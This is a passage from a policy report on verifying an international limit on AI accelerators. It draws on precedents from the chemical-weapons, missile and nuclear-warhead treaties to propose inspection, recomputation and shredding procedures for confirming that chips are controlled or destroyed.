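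A tap also can't detect work that stays inside the pod. To limit such work, Cankaya suggests filling the pod's spare memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it within a time limit. A server's own memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the random data are there, little room remains for a secret model. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can measure the difference in response time.

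### How accurate the checks must be

Clymer asked how good such methods would have to be to slow training with today's algorithms, and concluded that any one of these three would probably do it:

- **Accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory.** The host could then hide less than 5 percent on its declared servers, which is little more than it might have at secret sites anyway.
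- **Erasing the memory every few minutes.** A secret model that takes eight hours to upload would never arrive complete.
- **Recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 percent can be false.** The host could then smuggle out only one in 10,000 of its reinforcement-learning attempts. Published results already get worse when developers keep only one in 16.

Clymer guessed that a host would need at least a year to invent ways around any of these measures, but that estimate would not hold if AI systems were doing the research quickly. Clymer thought training would hardly slow without them. Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards. Existing recomputation left about 1 percent of the output unexplained, a hundred times too much.

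Frequent erasure looks like the least practical of the three. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory with random data takes tens of minutes, so a pod that had to do it every few minutes would have no time for other work. The other two seem more promising. With exact reruns, a host could not pass off a discrepancy as a rounding error, although inspectors would need about 30,000 clean samples to be 95 percent confident of the 0.01 percent standard. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful about both recomputation and accounting for memory, and expected prototypes within months.

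### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Much simpler methods might work if the host gave up some of the secrecy that all this equipment is meant to protect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published on 5 August, proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also question employees, walk through the data centres and use AI systems to search the records for suspicious activity.

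Such inspectors could check compliance with rules that power meters and network taps can't monitor. They might examine the jobs that use the most computing power to see whether those jobs are research on more capable models. They could enforce a limit on how long AI agents work unsupervised, or allow further training for medicine but not for hacking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how to verify the limits on research that MIRI wants in addition to limits on hardware. Verifying limits on research probably requires someone to see what the researchers are doing.

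The arrangement would have some precedent. According to AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in one dataset rely on the parties' own inspectors rather than an international body.

One objection is that companies would be giving their trade secrets to a rival country. The AI Frontiers commentary responds that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe people or break into networks. That may be true of many research ideas, but giving a rival permanent access to everything would be a huge concession, and governments may not accept the risk of theft as a reason to grant it. The commentary compares its proposed inspectors to those who counted nuclear warheads in Russia and the United States, but those inspectors weren't allowed to read the warheads' designs.

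The inspectors would also depend on the company's own records. Falsifying years of messages, code and job logs consistently would be very hard in a company with thousands of employees, some of whom might talk. Moving the forbidden project elsewhere would be easier. A reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong objected that a classified site would be closed to inspectors. The reply was that a refusal would itself justify pressure or even sabotage, as with a closed uranium-enrichment plant. This is more a threat than a method of verification, and it works only if the other side knows that the site exists.

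Whole-Lab Inspection and network taps might work best together. The company's logs would show what each job was supposed to be, and recomputing jobs would test whether the logs were accurate.

### The New START dispute over conversion

Even if a bandwidth cap works, the host can remove it. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage because the parties could lift the cap if large training runs became safe, but they acknowledge that it also makes the agreement very easy to break. If 100,000 accelerators each needed one fast cable, and each cable took two minutes to install, a host with 500 technicians on each shift could finish in under seven hours. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the site would then pass 10²⁴ operations after less than three more hours of training.

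New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, led to a long dispute over conversions that looked reversible. From February 2018, the treaty limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed. A side could take a launcher or bomber off the count by converting it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers and 56 submarine launch tubes, four on each of 14 boats. It then declared a total of 800.

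Russia's foreign ministry objected that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. If all 97 of them had counted, the American total would have been 897. Russia suspected, with some reason, that the United States could reverse the changes. The bombers and submarines stayed in service, and the other 20 tubes on each submarine could still launch nuclear missiles, so the Americans presumably kept the parts and skills needed for a reversal. The United States maintained that its procedures had made the converted tubes and bombers incapable of nuclear use, as the treaty required.

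The two positions are compatible, because an inspector could find that a tube was unable to launch a missile that day and still not know how long it would take to restore. The dispute was still unresolved when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, mainly over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

An agreement on accelerators should therefore specify how long a conversion must take to undo. Before the host converts all 3,125 racks at a site, it could convert a few, and the inspectors' engineers could try to restore them with the tools and spares available there. If the trial suggests the whole site could be restored in seven hours, its accelerators should still be counted and monitored live. If the host has sent its fast switches abroad and would need 45 days to replace them, inspectors could check the cabling every two weeks, though they would still have to monitor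 what the accelerators were doing between visits.

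## How the destruction of chemical weapons, missiles and nuclear warheads has been verified

The New START dispute arose because the bombers and submarines stayed in service after their conversion. Destroying a weapon avoids arguments about how quickly it could be converted back, but inspectors still have to establish that the state destroyed the real one and kept no others. They have done this for missiles since 1988 and for chemical weapons since 1997, with a good record for declared weapons. They have never done it for nuclear warheads under a treaty, because the owners will not let foreigners see inside them.

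### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty's Verification Annex sets out the detailed rules. The Federation of American Scientists has published part of it online as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

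Under these rules, a state has destroyed a chemical weapon when it has converted the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making such weapons, and has made the munitions permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. All three would pollute, and somebody might later recover buried or sunken weapons.

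The word "essentially" is a sensible concession, because a chemist might be able to rebuild a nerve agent from its breakdown products but would find it easier to start from fresh ingredients. A similar test would suit accelerators, treating one as beyond practical use once it is easier to replace than to repair. The test would require more thorough destruction if the agreement also stopped the sale of new accelerators, because a host would then put much more effort into salvage.

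The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The state declares every storage site, with coordinates and a site diagram, and lists the quantity of each chemical and the number and type of munitions. From then on, it may move weapons out of storage only to destroy them.
2. Inspectors check the declaration on site, adding seals as they count so that nobody can remove stock unnoticed. They can also tag any munition they choose, for sampling later.
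3. The state hands over the drawings, operating manuals and flow rates of its destruction plant. OPCW staff draft an inspection plan at least 270 days before work begins and visit the plant at least 240 days before. Inspectors get access for at least the last 60 days to install and test their instruments.
4. Before each shipment leaves storage, the state gives the inspectors at the plant at least four hours' written notice of its contents. They check what arrives.
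5. Inspectors may stay at the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. They check the type and quantity going in, follow the analysis of samples, examine what comes out and watch the mutilation of the metal parts.
6. After each destruction period, the OPCW confirms the state's report that it has destroyed the required quantity.

The tags guard against substitution, in which a state could keep its sarin, a nerve agent, by filling some shells with a harmless liquid and burning those instead. Inspectors choose which shells to tag while they are still in storage, perhaps years before they reach the plant, and the tagged shells must be sampled before destruction operations end. The state doesn't know in advance which shells the inspectors will choose, and a tag shows whether anyone has tried to move it to another shell. Inspectors of accelerators could similarly choose some boards during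 the inventory and test them again just before they are destroyed.

The rules also required a state to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous category of chemical weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and everything within ten. Early destruction was meant to build confidence without making any member less secure in the meantime. Equal percentages would be harder to agree on for accelerators if one side had far more of them, because the side with fewer would stay behind by the same ratio until destruction was complete.

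The work was very slow. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and allowed no extension beyond April 2012. The United States finished eleven years late, on 7 July 2023, when workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed its last declared munition. The OPCW confirmed the same day that this was also the last munition in any member's declared stockpile (OPCW, 2023). The American work took more than 30 years, according to VOA. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The verified total for all members was 72,304 tonnes, and the OPCW planned to keep monitoring the last two American plants as they closed and disposed of their waste (OPCW, 2023).

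Destroying accelerators would probably not take as long. Assuming each board weighs 2 kilograms, 100,000 of them weigh only 200 tonnes, and destroying them doesn't require a special plant to contain nerve gas. The inspectors' preparation might be a larger part of the delay. A 270-day lead time would be far too long for a shredder, but inspectors would still need to see the machine and test their equipment before the first accelerator went in.

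### Closing, converting and destroying the factories

OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* describes the Convention's separate rules for production plants, which are meant to stop states from replacing the weapons they destroy. The state first closes the plant by disconnecting the production equipment and utilities, bolting plates over pipe ends so that no chemicals can enter or leave, and cutting the road and rail links that heavy vehicles would need. Inspectors confirm the inventory and fit seals, and can then return up to four times a year. Finally, the state destroys the equipment and the buildings, and inspectors check each item against the inventory.

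Closure resembles the shutdown of a data centre, including the disconnection of the power supply. The road and rail rule is worth adopting too, because requiring a host to block the loading docks of a powered-down data centre would make it harder to remove servers or bring in replacement parts unnoticed.

A state could ask to convert a plant to peaceful production instead, but it had to justify the request and other members had to approve it. The state had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove the buildings' special features. The plant could never again make or use the chemicals on the Convention's two most restrictive lists. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then decides what checks should follow.

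These rules would work less well for accelerators. A computation leaves no residue that inspectors could test for, as they can with a banned chemical. It is also unclear what would count as specialised equipment. The fast network switches are the nearest equivalent, because the accelerators can do both permitted and prohibited work. Since an accelerator's working life is probably much shorter than ten years, inspectors should keep their right of access to the building even after the host has replaced all the hardware.

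Two other provisions would be easier to apply to AI accelerators. Some states temporarily converted production plants to destroy chemical weapons. The Convention required that restarting production at such a plant take at least as long as at one that was closed and under maintenance. This is a precedent for judging a conversion by how long it takes to undo, though the Convention only compares restart times and doesn't set a minimum number of days.

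The other provision applies when a state and the Executive Council cannot agree on a verification plan. Inspectors then monitor the destruction continuously, both in person and with instruments on site, so the state can't escape inspection by dragging out the negotiations. An agreement on accelerators could similarly require resident inspectors when a host rejects every proposed camera position.

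### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed, as the OPCW repeated in May 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW had already verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria declared (OPCW, 2026).

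The declaration was incomplete, however. OPCW staff found gaps and inconsistencies in it, which they investigated from 2014 onwards. In 2023, the organisation still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. The inspectors had good reason to think something was missing, but they could not find it while President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled their access.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of the sites (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the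 bombs matched those used in attacks in March and April 2017, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

In June, Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and the hidden munitions. In July, the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting rights that Syria had lost five years earlier for using poison gas. It also approved a plan to destroy part of the newly declared stock at a site north of Damascus, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs were presumably empty, since ThePrint describes the mission as covering unfilled munitions and equipment.

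The search continues, though mines, damaged sites and missing records have slowed it. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Convention's members on 24 November that a team had identified more equipment early that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, says in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) that he does not believe a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

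The OPCW was right that Syria's declared chemicals were gone, but Syria still had chemical weapons. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that an early IAEA system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards.

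As a remedy, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a place it suspects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states have tended not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring finds an anomaly in computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. Automatic inspections might have helped in Syria, where the inspectors already had doubts, but they would help less with a hidden data centre that produced no anomaly.

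How much an incomplete declaration matters depends on what a few hidden items can do. A few dozen chemical bombs, once filled, could kill many people on the day they were dropped. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 42 hidden H100s would need about nine months to reach the strict limit of 10²⁴ operations and about 380 years to reach the looser limit of 5 × 10²⁶. A fair number of accelerators could therefore be missing from a declaration under the looser limit, but the strict limit would require a declaration almost as complete as Syria's should have been.

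### Missiles cut up for inspectors and satellites

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, three years after the treaty took effect, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

The treaty specified how to destroy each part. Crews burned the rocket fuel or blew up the rocket stages, and crushed what was left. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut up the vehicles that had carried and launched missiles. During the first six months, each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them. Inspectors from the other side watched.

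Some of the cuts had to be made away from assembly joints, because a wing that has only been unbolted can be bolted back on. Removing an accelerator from its socket is reversible in the same way, so an agreement should require damage to the processor and memory themselves.

START I extended physical destruction to long-range weapons. To eliminate a missile silo, a state dug it up or blew it up, then left the hole open to view for 90 days. It cut bombers into large pieces and also left them in the open for 90 days, so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. The United States cut up several hundred B-52s this way at an air base in Arizona. The method cost the observing side little because it did not have to send anyone.

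Verification by satellite required states not to interfere with the satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 33 arms-control treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's monitoring and seven that forbid concealment from it. All 17 are in two-party treaties. The researchers would like a multilateral AI treaty to include such protections too.

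Satellites could not confirm the destruction of accelerators, because broken boards would look like any other scrap from above and no one could tell whether they had ever worked. But the same method might suit the equipment around them. A host required by an agreement to dismantle a data centre could cut up the transformers and cooling towers and leave the pieces in the yard for 90 days. That would be good evidence that the site could not quickly resume work, though it would not show where the accelerators had gone.

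Destroying existing missiles didn't prevent a state from making more. The Soviet Union could still legally build the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. So for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the traffic leaving its gate for banned missiles. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

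Inspectors might similarly have to live beside factories that make permitted inference chips, to check that no prohibited chips leave with them. They would have few factories to watch, because the supply chain is narrow. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, whereas a car could carry hundreds of AI processors. Checking vehicles at the gate would therefore not be enough, and inspectors of chip factories would probably also have to count chips inside.

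Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of INF, START I or New START, and says that verification detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Detection did not keep the INF Treaty in force, however. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Why nobody has verified the destruction of a warhead

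The INF Treaty allowed a country to remove and keep a missile's nuclear warhead before destroying the missile. Inspectors therefore watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles without confirming that any warheads were destroyed. Later treaties limited the number of warheads deployed on missiles but did not require anyone to verify what happened to removed warheads.

The United States and Russia have each dismantled thousands of warheads since the Cold War without giving the other side that proof. South Africa comes closest to being an exception. It took apart its six completed bombs before announcing in 1993 that they had existed, so the IAEA could only reconstruct events from the records, the remaining parts and the recovered uranium. Some governments have practised verified dismantlement, but only in exercises and research projects.

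The difficulty is authenticating a warhead that arrives in a closed container, which the inspector may not open because the design is secret. The container could hold a dummy while the host keeps the real warhead. Nuclear material emits radiation, so a detector outside the container could help the inspector determine whether the warhead is real, but a detailed measurement could also reveal what the warhead contains and how its parts fit together.

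Inspectors can make the measurement in two main ways. They can check a few **attributes**, which are properties that any warhead of the declared kind should have. For example, they might check that the container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and that the plutonium has the mix of isotopes (variants of the element) typical of weapons. Alternatively, they can record a genuine warhead's radiation pattern as a **template** and check whether other warheads of the same type match it.

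| | Attributes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector learns | The object has the agreed properties | The object matches the reference |
| What the inspector needs first | Agreed thresholds | A genuine reference object |
| How a host might cheat | Put suitable plutonium in the container without a warhead | Supply a false reference |
| Equivalent for an accelerator | It performs a test job at the declared speed | Its X-ray image matches that of a known H100 |

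A template is generally harder to fool, because a dummy has to reproduce the whole pattern and not just pass a few thresholds. But if the host supplies a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy will match. One solution is for inspectors to choose the reference at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

Both methods need an **information barrier** to protect the design. This device takes the full measurement inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. The template must also stay secret, so the parties might keep it in a store that neither can open alone.

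Each side may suspect the other of tampering with the barrier. The host fears that the inspector has hidden a transmitter in the box, and the inspector fears that the host has programmed it to report a pass whenever somebody presses a hidden switch. Neither wants the other to be the last to handle it. They can reduce the risk by building several identical boxes and letting the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. If the host rigs one, there is then a good chance that the inspector will dismantle it. But once a box has measured a real warhead, the host may never let the inspector examine it again, in case it has stored secret information.

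### A test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way round this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method avoids recording the secret, rather than recording it and hiding it behind a barrier. They took the idea from cryptography, in which a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

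The inspector fires neutrons through the container towards an array of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form a picture like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead should produce.

Suppose that, if the warhead is genuine, 600 neutrons should reach one detector and 1,500 should reach another, which is behind a thinner part. The host preloads the first detector with 4,400 counts and the second with 3,500, so that each total should be 5,000. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector reads about 5,000 on every detector after the test and can't learn the warhead's design from the readings.

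Neutron counts vary at random, and the size of this variation could in principle also reveal information about the warhead. A count that averages 5,000 normally varies by about √5,000, or 71. The host therefore gives the preloaded counts the same kind of random variation, known as a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so a total that averages 5,000 varies by about 71 whether the warhead contributed 600 or 1,500.

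If the host substitutes a dummy that lets 1,000 neutrons through to the first detector instead of 600, the total there will be about 5,400. That exceeds the expected 5,000 by more than five times the normal variation, so the inspector would notice. A failed test might reveal something about the object, but an honest host that prepares the detectors correctly should not have to worry about that.

The host could try to cheat by preloading the first detector with 4,000 counts, to suit the dummy. The protocol guards against this by having the host prepare two sets of detectors. The inspector then randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the object under test. If the set made for the dummy is used on the reference warhead, the first detector will read 4,600, revealing the fraud. The host has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it once, but less than one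 chance in a thousand of doing so ten times in a row.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method only in computer simulations. In 2016, Philippe and colleagues demonstrated it physically in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. They showed that detectors without electronics could tell whether two objects were identical. The detectors contain a gel in which neutrons create bubbles, so there is no computer for either side to rig. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and inspectors must keep track of each warhead from the test until its dismantlement.

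Most accelerators would not need such elaborate protection, because inspectors can buy their own reference unit. One reference unit can serve for the thousands of accelerators that share its design. Secret military accelerators, and those that a company designs for its own data centres and never sells, would be more like warheads. For these, inspectors could choose a reference at random from racks that are doing real work, as they might take a warhead from a missile on duty.

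Information barriers would be more useful for checking what accelerators do than for identifying them. The sealed auditing room that Cankaya proposes for rerunning AI workloads is such a barrier, since only a brief verdict leaves it. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to verifying destruction. Inspectors could watch an ordinary accelerator being shredded, whereas they would probably have to wait outside while technicians dismantled a warhead.

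### Numbers, cost and civilian use

A single large data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 37 times as many accelerators as the INF Treaty had missiles to destroy. Checking each accelerator for only one minute would take one inspector 1,667 hours, which is manageable for one site, but few international inspectorates are large. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspection force at about 100 people. If each data centre needed ten resident inspectors, a force of that size could cover only ten sites.

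They also expect recruitment to be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses experienced staff. But an inspectorate that verified the destruction of accelerators would need far fewer of these engineers than one that had to interpret training jobs, because electricians and hardware technicians could do most of the work.

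The inspections may still be affordable. Baker roughly estimates that on-site inspections of AI data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less, including the cost of inspectors and interruptions to the sites. The estimate is for checks on how chips are used, not on their destruction.

Destroying accelerators would cost far more in lost hardware than in inspections. Three million H100s would cost about $94 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and Clymer estimated that Google alone had computing capacity equivalent to roughly that many. Chemical weapons were much easier to give up. VOA calls the American stockpile obsolete, and as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Owners of destroyed accelerators would also lose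 years of income from them.

The INF Treaty is better evidence that states will destroy things they value, because many of the missiles destroyed under it were nearly new. But each side gave up only one class of nuclear missile and kept thousands of other nuclear missiles. A comparable agreement on accelerators would probably let states keep a supervised stock for hospitals, banks and other permitted users. Inspectors then could not treat the presence of an accelerator as a violation in itself, and would have to check each one against the inventory.

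The treaties also had time to develop. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles four years before they accepted them for the more important long-range ones. Inspection methods written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. If governments took four years to move from a trial agreement to a serious one, the trial agreement's limits would probably be out of date before the serious one took effect.

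## Destroying an accelerator and proving it

Under the INF Treaty, disassembling a missile did not count as destroying it. Accelerators can also be disassembled, so a host that handed over 100,000 ruined circuit boards might still keep nearly all the parts that made them valuable. Inspectors need to know which parts must be ruined before they can judge a method of destruction.

### Which parts are worth saving

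An H100 made for a server is a circuit board with a metal cooler on top. The package, a flat block a few centimetres across that contains the expensive silicon, sits under the cooler in the middle of the board. The logic die, which does the calculations, is at the centre of the package. Five stacks of thin chips, called high-bandwidth memory, sit beside the die. A slice of silicon under the die and memory carries the very fine wiring between them. Small circuits around the package, called power stages, convert the supply voltage to the one volt or so that the processor uses. Connectors on the underside of the board carry power and the fast links to other accelerators. The switches that join those links are on separate boards.

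An accelerator's parts differ greatly in value. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the costs of the parts in the H100's successor. The last figure in the table is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Could somebody reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | $2,900 | Yes, inside an intact package; separately, only with great difficulty |
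| Logic dies | $900 | Yes, inside an intact package |
| Packaging | $1,100, plus about $1,000 for packages that fail in production | Yes, if nobody has broken it |
| Board, power stages, connectors and the rest | About $500 | Yes, but substitutes are easy to buy |

Memory and packaging are also the hardest parts to replace. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Three companies make 97 percent of high-bandwidth memory, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). The paper also reports that Chinese companies bought about 7 million stacks from Samsung in the month before American export controls took effect in December 2024.

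A finished accelerator is worth far more than its parts, so a salvager would much rather recover a working package than loose components. In China, where B200s are smuggled in, a server with eight of them cost more than 3 million yuan in 2025, or about $52,000 per accelerator.

Some businesses already have most of the skills needed to repair a deliberately damaged accelerator. NVIDIA can't legally repair banned accelerators in China, so about a dozen small firms do, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). These firms fix faults in the board and memory and replace broken parts. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, mostly H100s, and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. Another can repair up to 200 a month. The larger firm charges $1,400 to $2,800, less than a tenth of what a new H100 cost in 2025.

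Other Chinese factories move processors from one board to another. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a production line that rebuilds gaming cards. Workers test each card, use heat to remove the processor and memory chips, clean the chips, apply new solder and mount them on a board built for servers. They then run the rebuilt card for 24 hours to test it. One factory reportedly converted more than 4,000 cards in a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

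An H100 would be harder to transplant in some ways, because its package is larger and more expensive to ruin. But its memory is inside the package, so everything valuable would come off the board in one piece. If a similar factory could salvage 4,000 H100s in a month, those chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three days, based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed.

It is less clear whether anyone could take the memory out of the package. The American controls covered unattached memory stacks but not stacks attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this by attaching Samsung memory weakly to very simple chips, so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted in the SemiWiki forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, suspected that the companies used a weak solder that melts at a low temperature. Grunewald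 and Akula report that SemiAnalysis has since judged that this trade has stopped.

The makers of those chips wanted the memory to come off. In an ordinary accelerator it is attached much more firmly, and manufacturers cannot recover the die or the memory when packaging fails, according to Epoch AI. But a manufacturer can usually order more memory, while a host under a worldwide limit on accelerators could not, and so would have reason to spend much more on recovering it. The 500,000 stacks in 100,000 H100s would be enough for 62,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each, if the two types of memory were compatible. It seems safer to require that the memory be destroyed as well.

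### Seven methods of destruction

Destruction has to leave neither the accelerator nor its valuable parts practicably usable. Most of the obvious methods fail that test.

| Method | What stays usable | What an inspector can see |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the firmware | Everything, once somebody reloads it | The accelerator doesn't start |
| Blowing fuses inside the chip | The memory and board, and the processor if there is a way round the fuse | A reading that the chip itself supplies |
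| Cutting the connectors | The whole package, on a new board | The cut |
| Drilling | Any die or memory stack that the drill missed | The hole, and what it went through |
| Crushing | Perhaps some memory stacks | Cracks, if the cooler is off |
| Shredding | Only the metals, if the pieces are small enough | The board going in and the fragments coming out |
| Melting | Only the metals | Something melting, but not what it was |

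Wiping the firmware hardly counts as destruction, because a technician with a copy can reinstall it. Many processors also contain fuses, tiny links that a pulse of current can permanently break. Manufacturers use them to switch off faulty sections or lock settings, and could design one that disables the whole processor. But an inspector would have to trust that the design has no bypass, and Baker and colleagues warn that the suppliers of security features inside chips may not be trustworthy. A blown fuse would also leave the memory undamaged.

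Cutting an accelerator's connectors destroys only the cheapest part, though it looks convincing. Drilling through the logic die is better because silicon is brittle and a hole ruins the die. To ruin an H100's memory as well, the operator would need to drill at least five more holes in exactly the right places.

Heating an accelerator to too low a temperature can help the host salvage its parts. The solder on a circuit board melts at about 220°C, which a processor can survive, so salvagers use heat to remove parts. Copper melts at 1,085°C and silicon at 1,414°C. A furnace hot enough to melt both leaves nothing to salvage or examine, so it would work best as a second step, after inspectors have checked the fragments from a shredder.

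Shredding is the most practical main method, but whether it is enough depends on the size of the pieces. The H100's logic die is roughly 3 centimetres across, so a shredder that produced 4-centimetre pieces could let one through whole. A memory stack is only about 1 centimetre square and less than a millimetre thick, so it could slip diagonally through a sieve with 8-millimetre square holes, which measure about 11 millimetres corner to corner. A whole stack could not pass through 5-millimetre holes, which measure about 7 millimetres corner to corner.

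A workable standard would therefore require every fragment of the package to fall through a sieve with 5-millimetre square holes, with anything left on top going back into the shredder. The Technical Body should revise the hole size if manufacturers start using smaller stacks or building processors from many small dies. Some power stages might survive, but they are ordinary parts that a host could buy anyway.

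Article V, paragraph 7 allows a weaker alternative to destruction, "rendering permanently inoperable", which an accelerator with a hole through its logic die would arguably satisfy. A separate sentence bans salvage and resale of the components unless the Technical Body allows it. Enforcing that ban requires someone to watch the remains, possibly for years, which isn't necessary if they are 5-millimetre fragments.

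### Why erasing the data is not enough

Companies that retire computers usually follow a standard for erasing data, and an accelerator's owner might offer the paperwork from that process as proof of destruction. One widely used standard, the US government's NIST SP 800-88 guidelines, has three grades called clear, purge and destroy. Clearing prevents data recovery by ordinary methods, purging should also prevent recovery in a laboratory, and destroying also makes the storage device unusable.

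All three grades are meant to stop anyone recovering the data, and the first two exist partly so that owners can safely resell their equipment. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so unplugging an H100 erases nearly all the data on it without harming the accelerator. Most of what remains is in a small chip that stores firmware. If the owner ground that chip to dust, a repair shop could solder on a new one for a few dollars.

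The drives in the same server can't train anything, but they need careful erasure because they may hold customers' records or a finished AI model. The machines that the US National Security Agency approves for destroying classified solid-state drives grind them into pieces of about 2 millimetres, which is smaller than destroying an accelerator requires. The owner should remove the drives first and deal with them under its own rules. A recycling company's certificate of data destruction would not be evidence to inspectors that the accelerators no longer work.

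### From the rack to the certificate

Baker outlines "elimination inspections" for AI chips, in which inspectors watch the destruction and leave surveillance equipment running while they are away. The inspections are meant to catch a host that diverts chips and falsely reports melting them. Article V, paragraph 7 adds the approved methods and a destruction certificate. A full procedure could have nine steps, each blocking a particular fraud.

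1. The inspectors select the accelerators from the inventory. A host that had to give up 10,000 and could choose them itself would offer the ones that were already broken.
2. They authenticate a random sample while the racks still have power, using test jobs, and match every board to its tag or fingerprint. This guards against dummies.
3. Technicians take out the boards, remove the coolers and pack 32 boards to a crate. The inspectors seal each crate, so that nobody can swap boards overnight without leaving a trace.
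4. The inspectors escort the crates to the shredder, which prevents a swap on the way. It would be simpler to bring the shredder to the data centre than to send 200 tonnes of working accelerators along public roads.
5. An inspector checks the seals and tags again, looks inside the empty machine and watches every board go in. A false floor or a second chute could otherwise carry some boards out whole.
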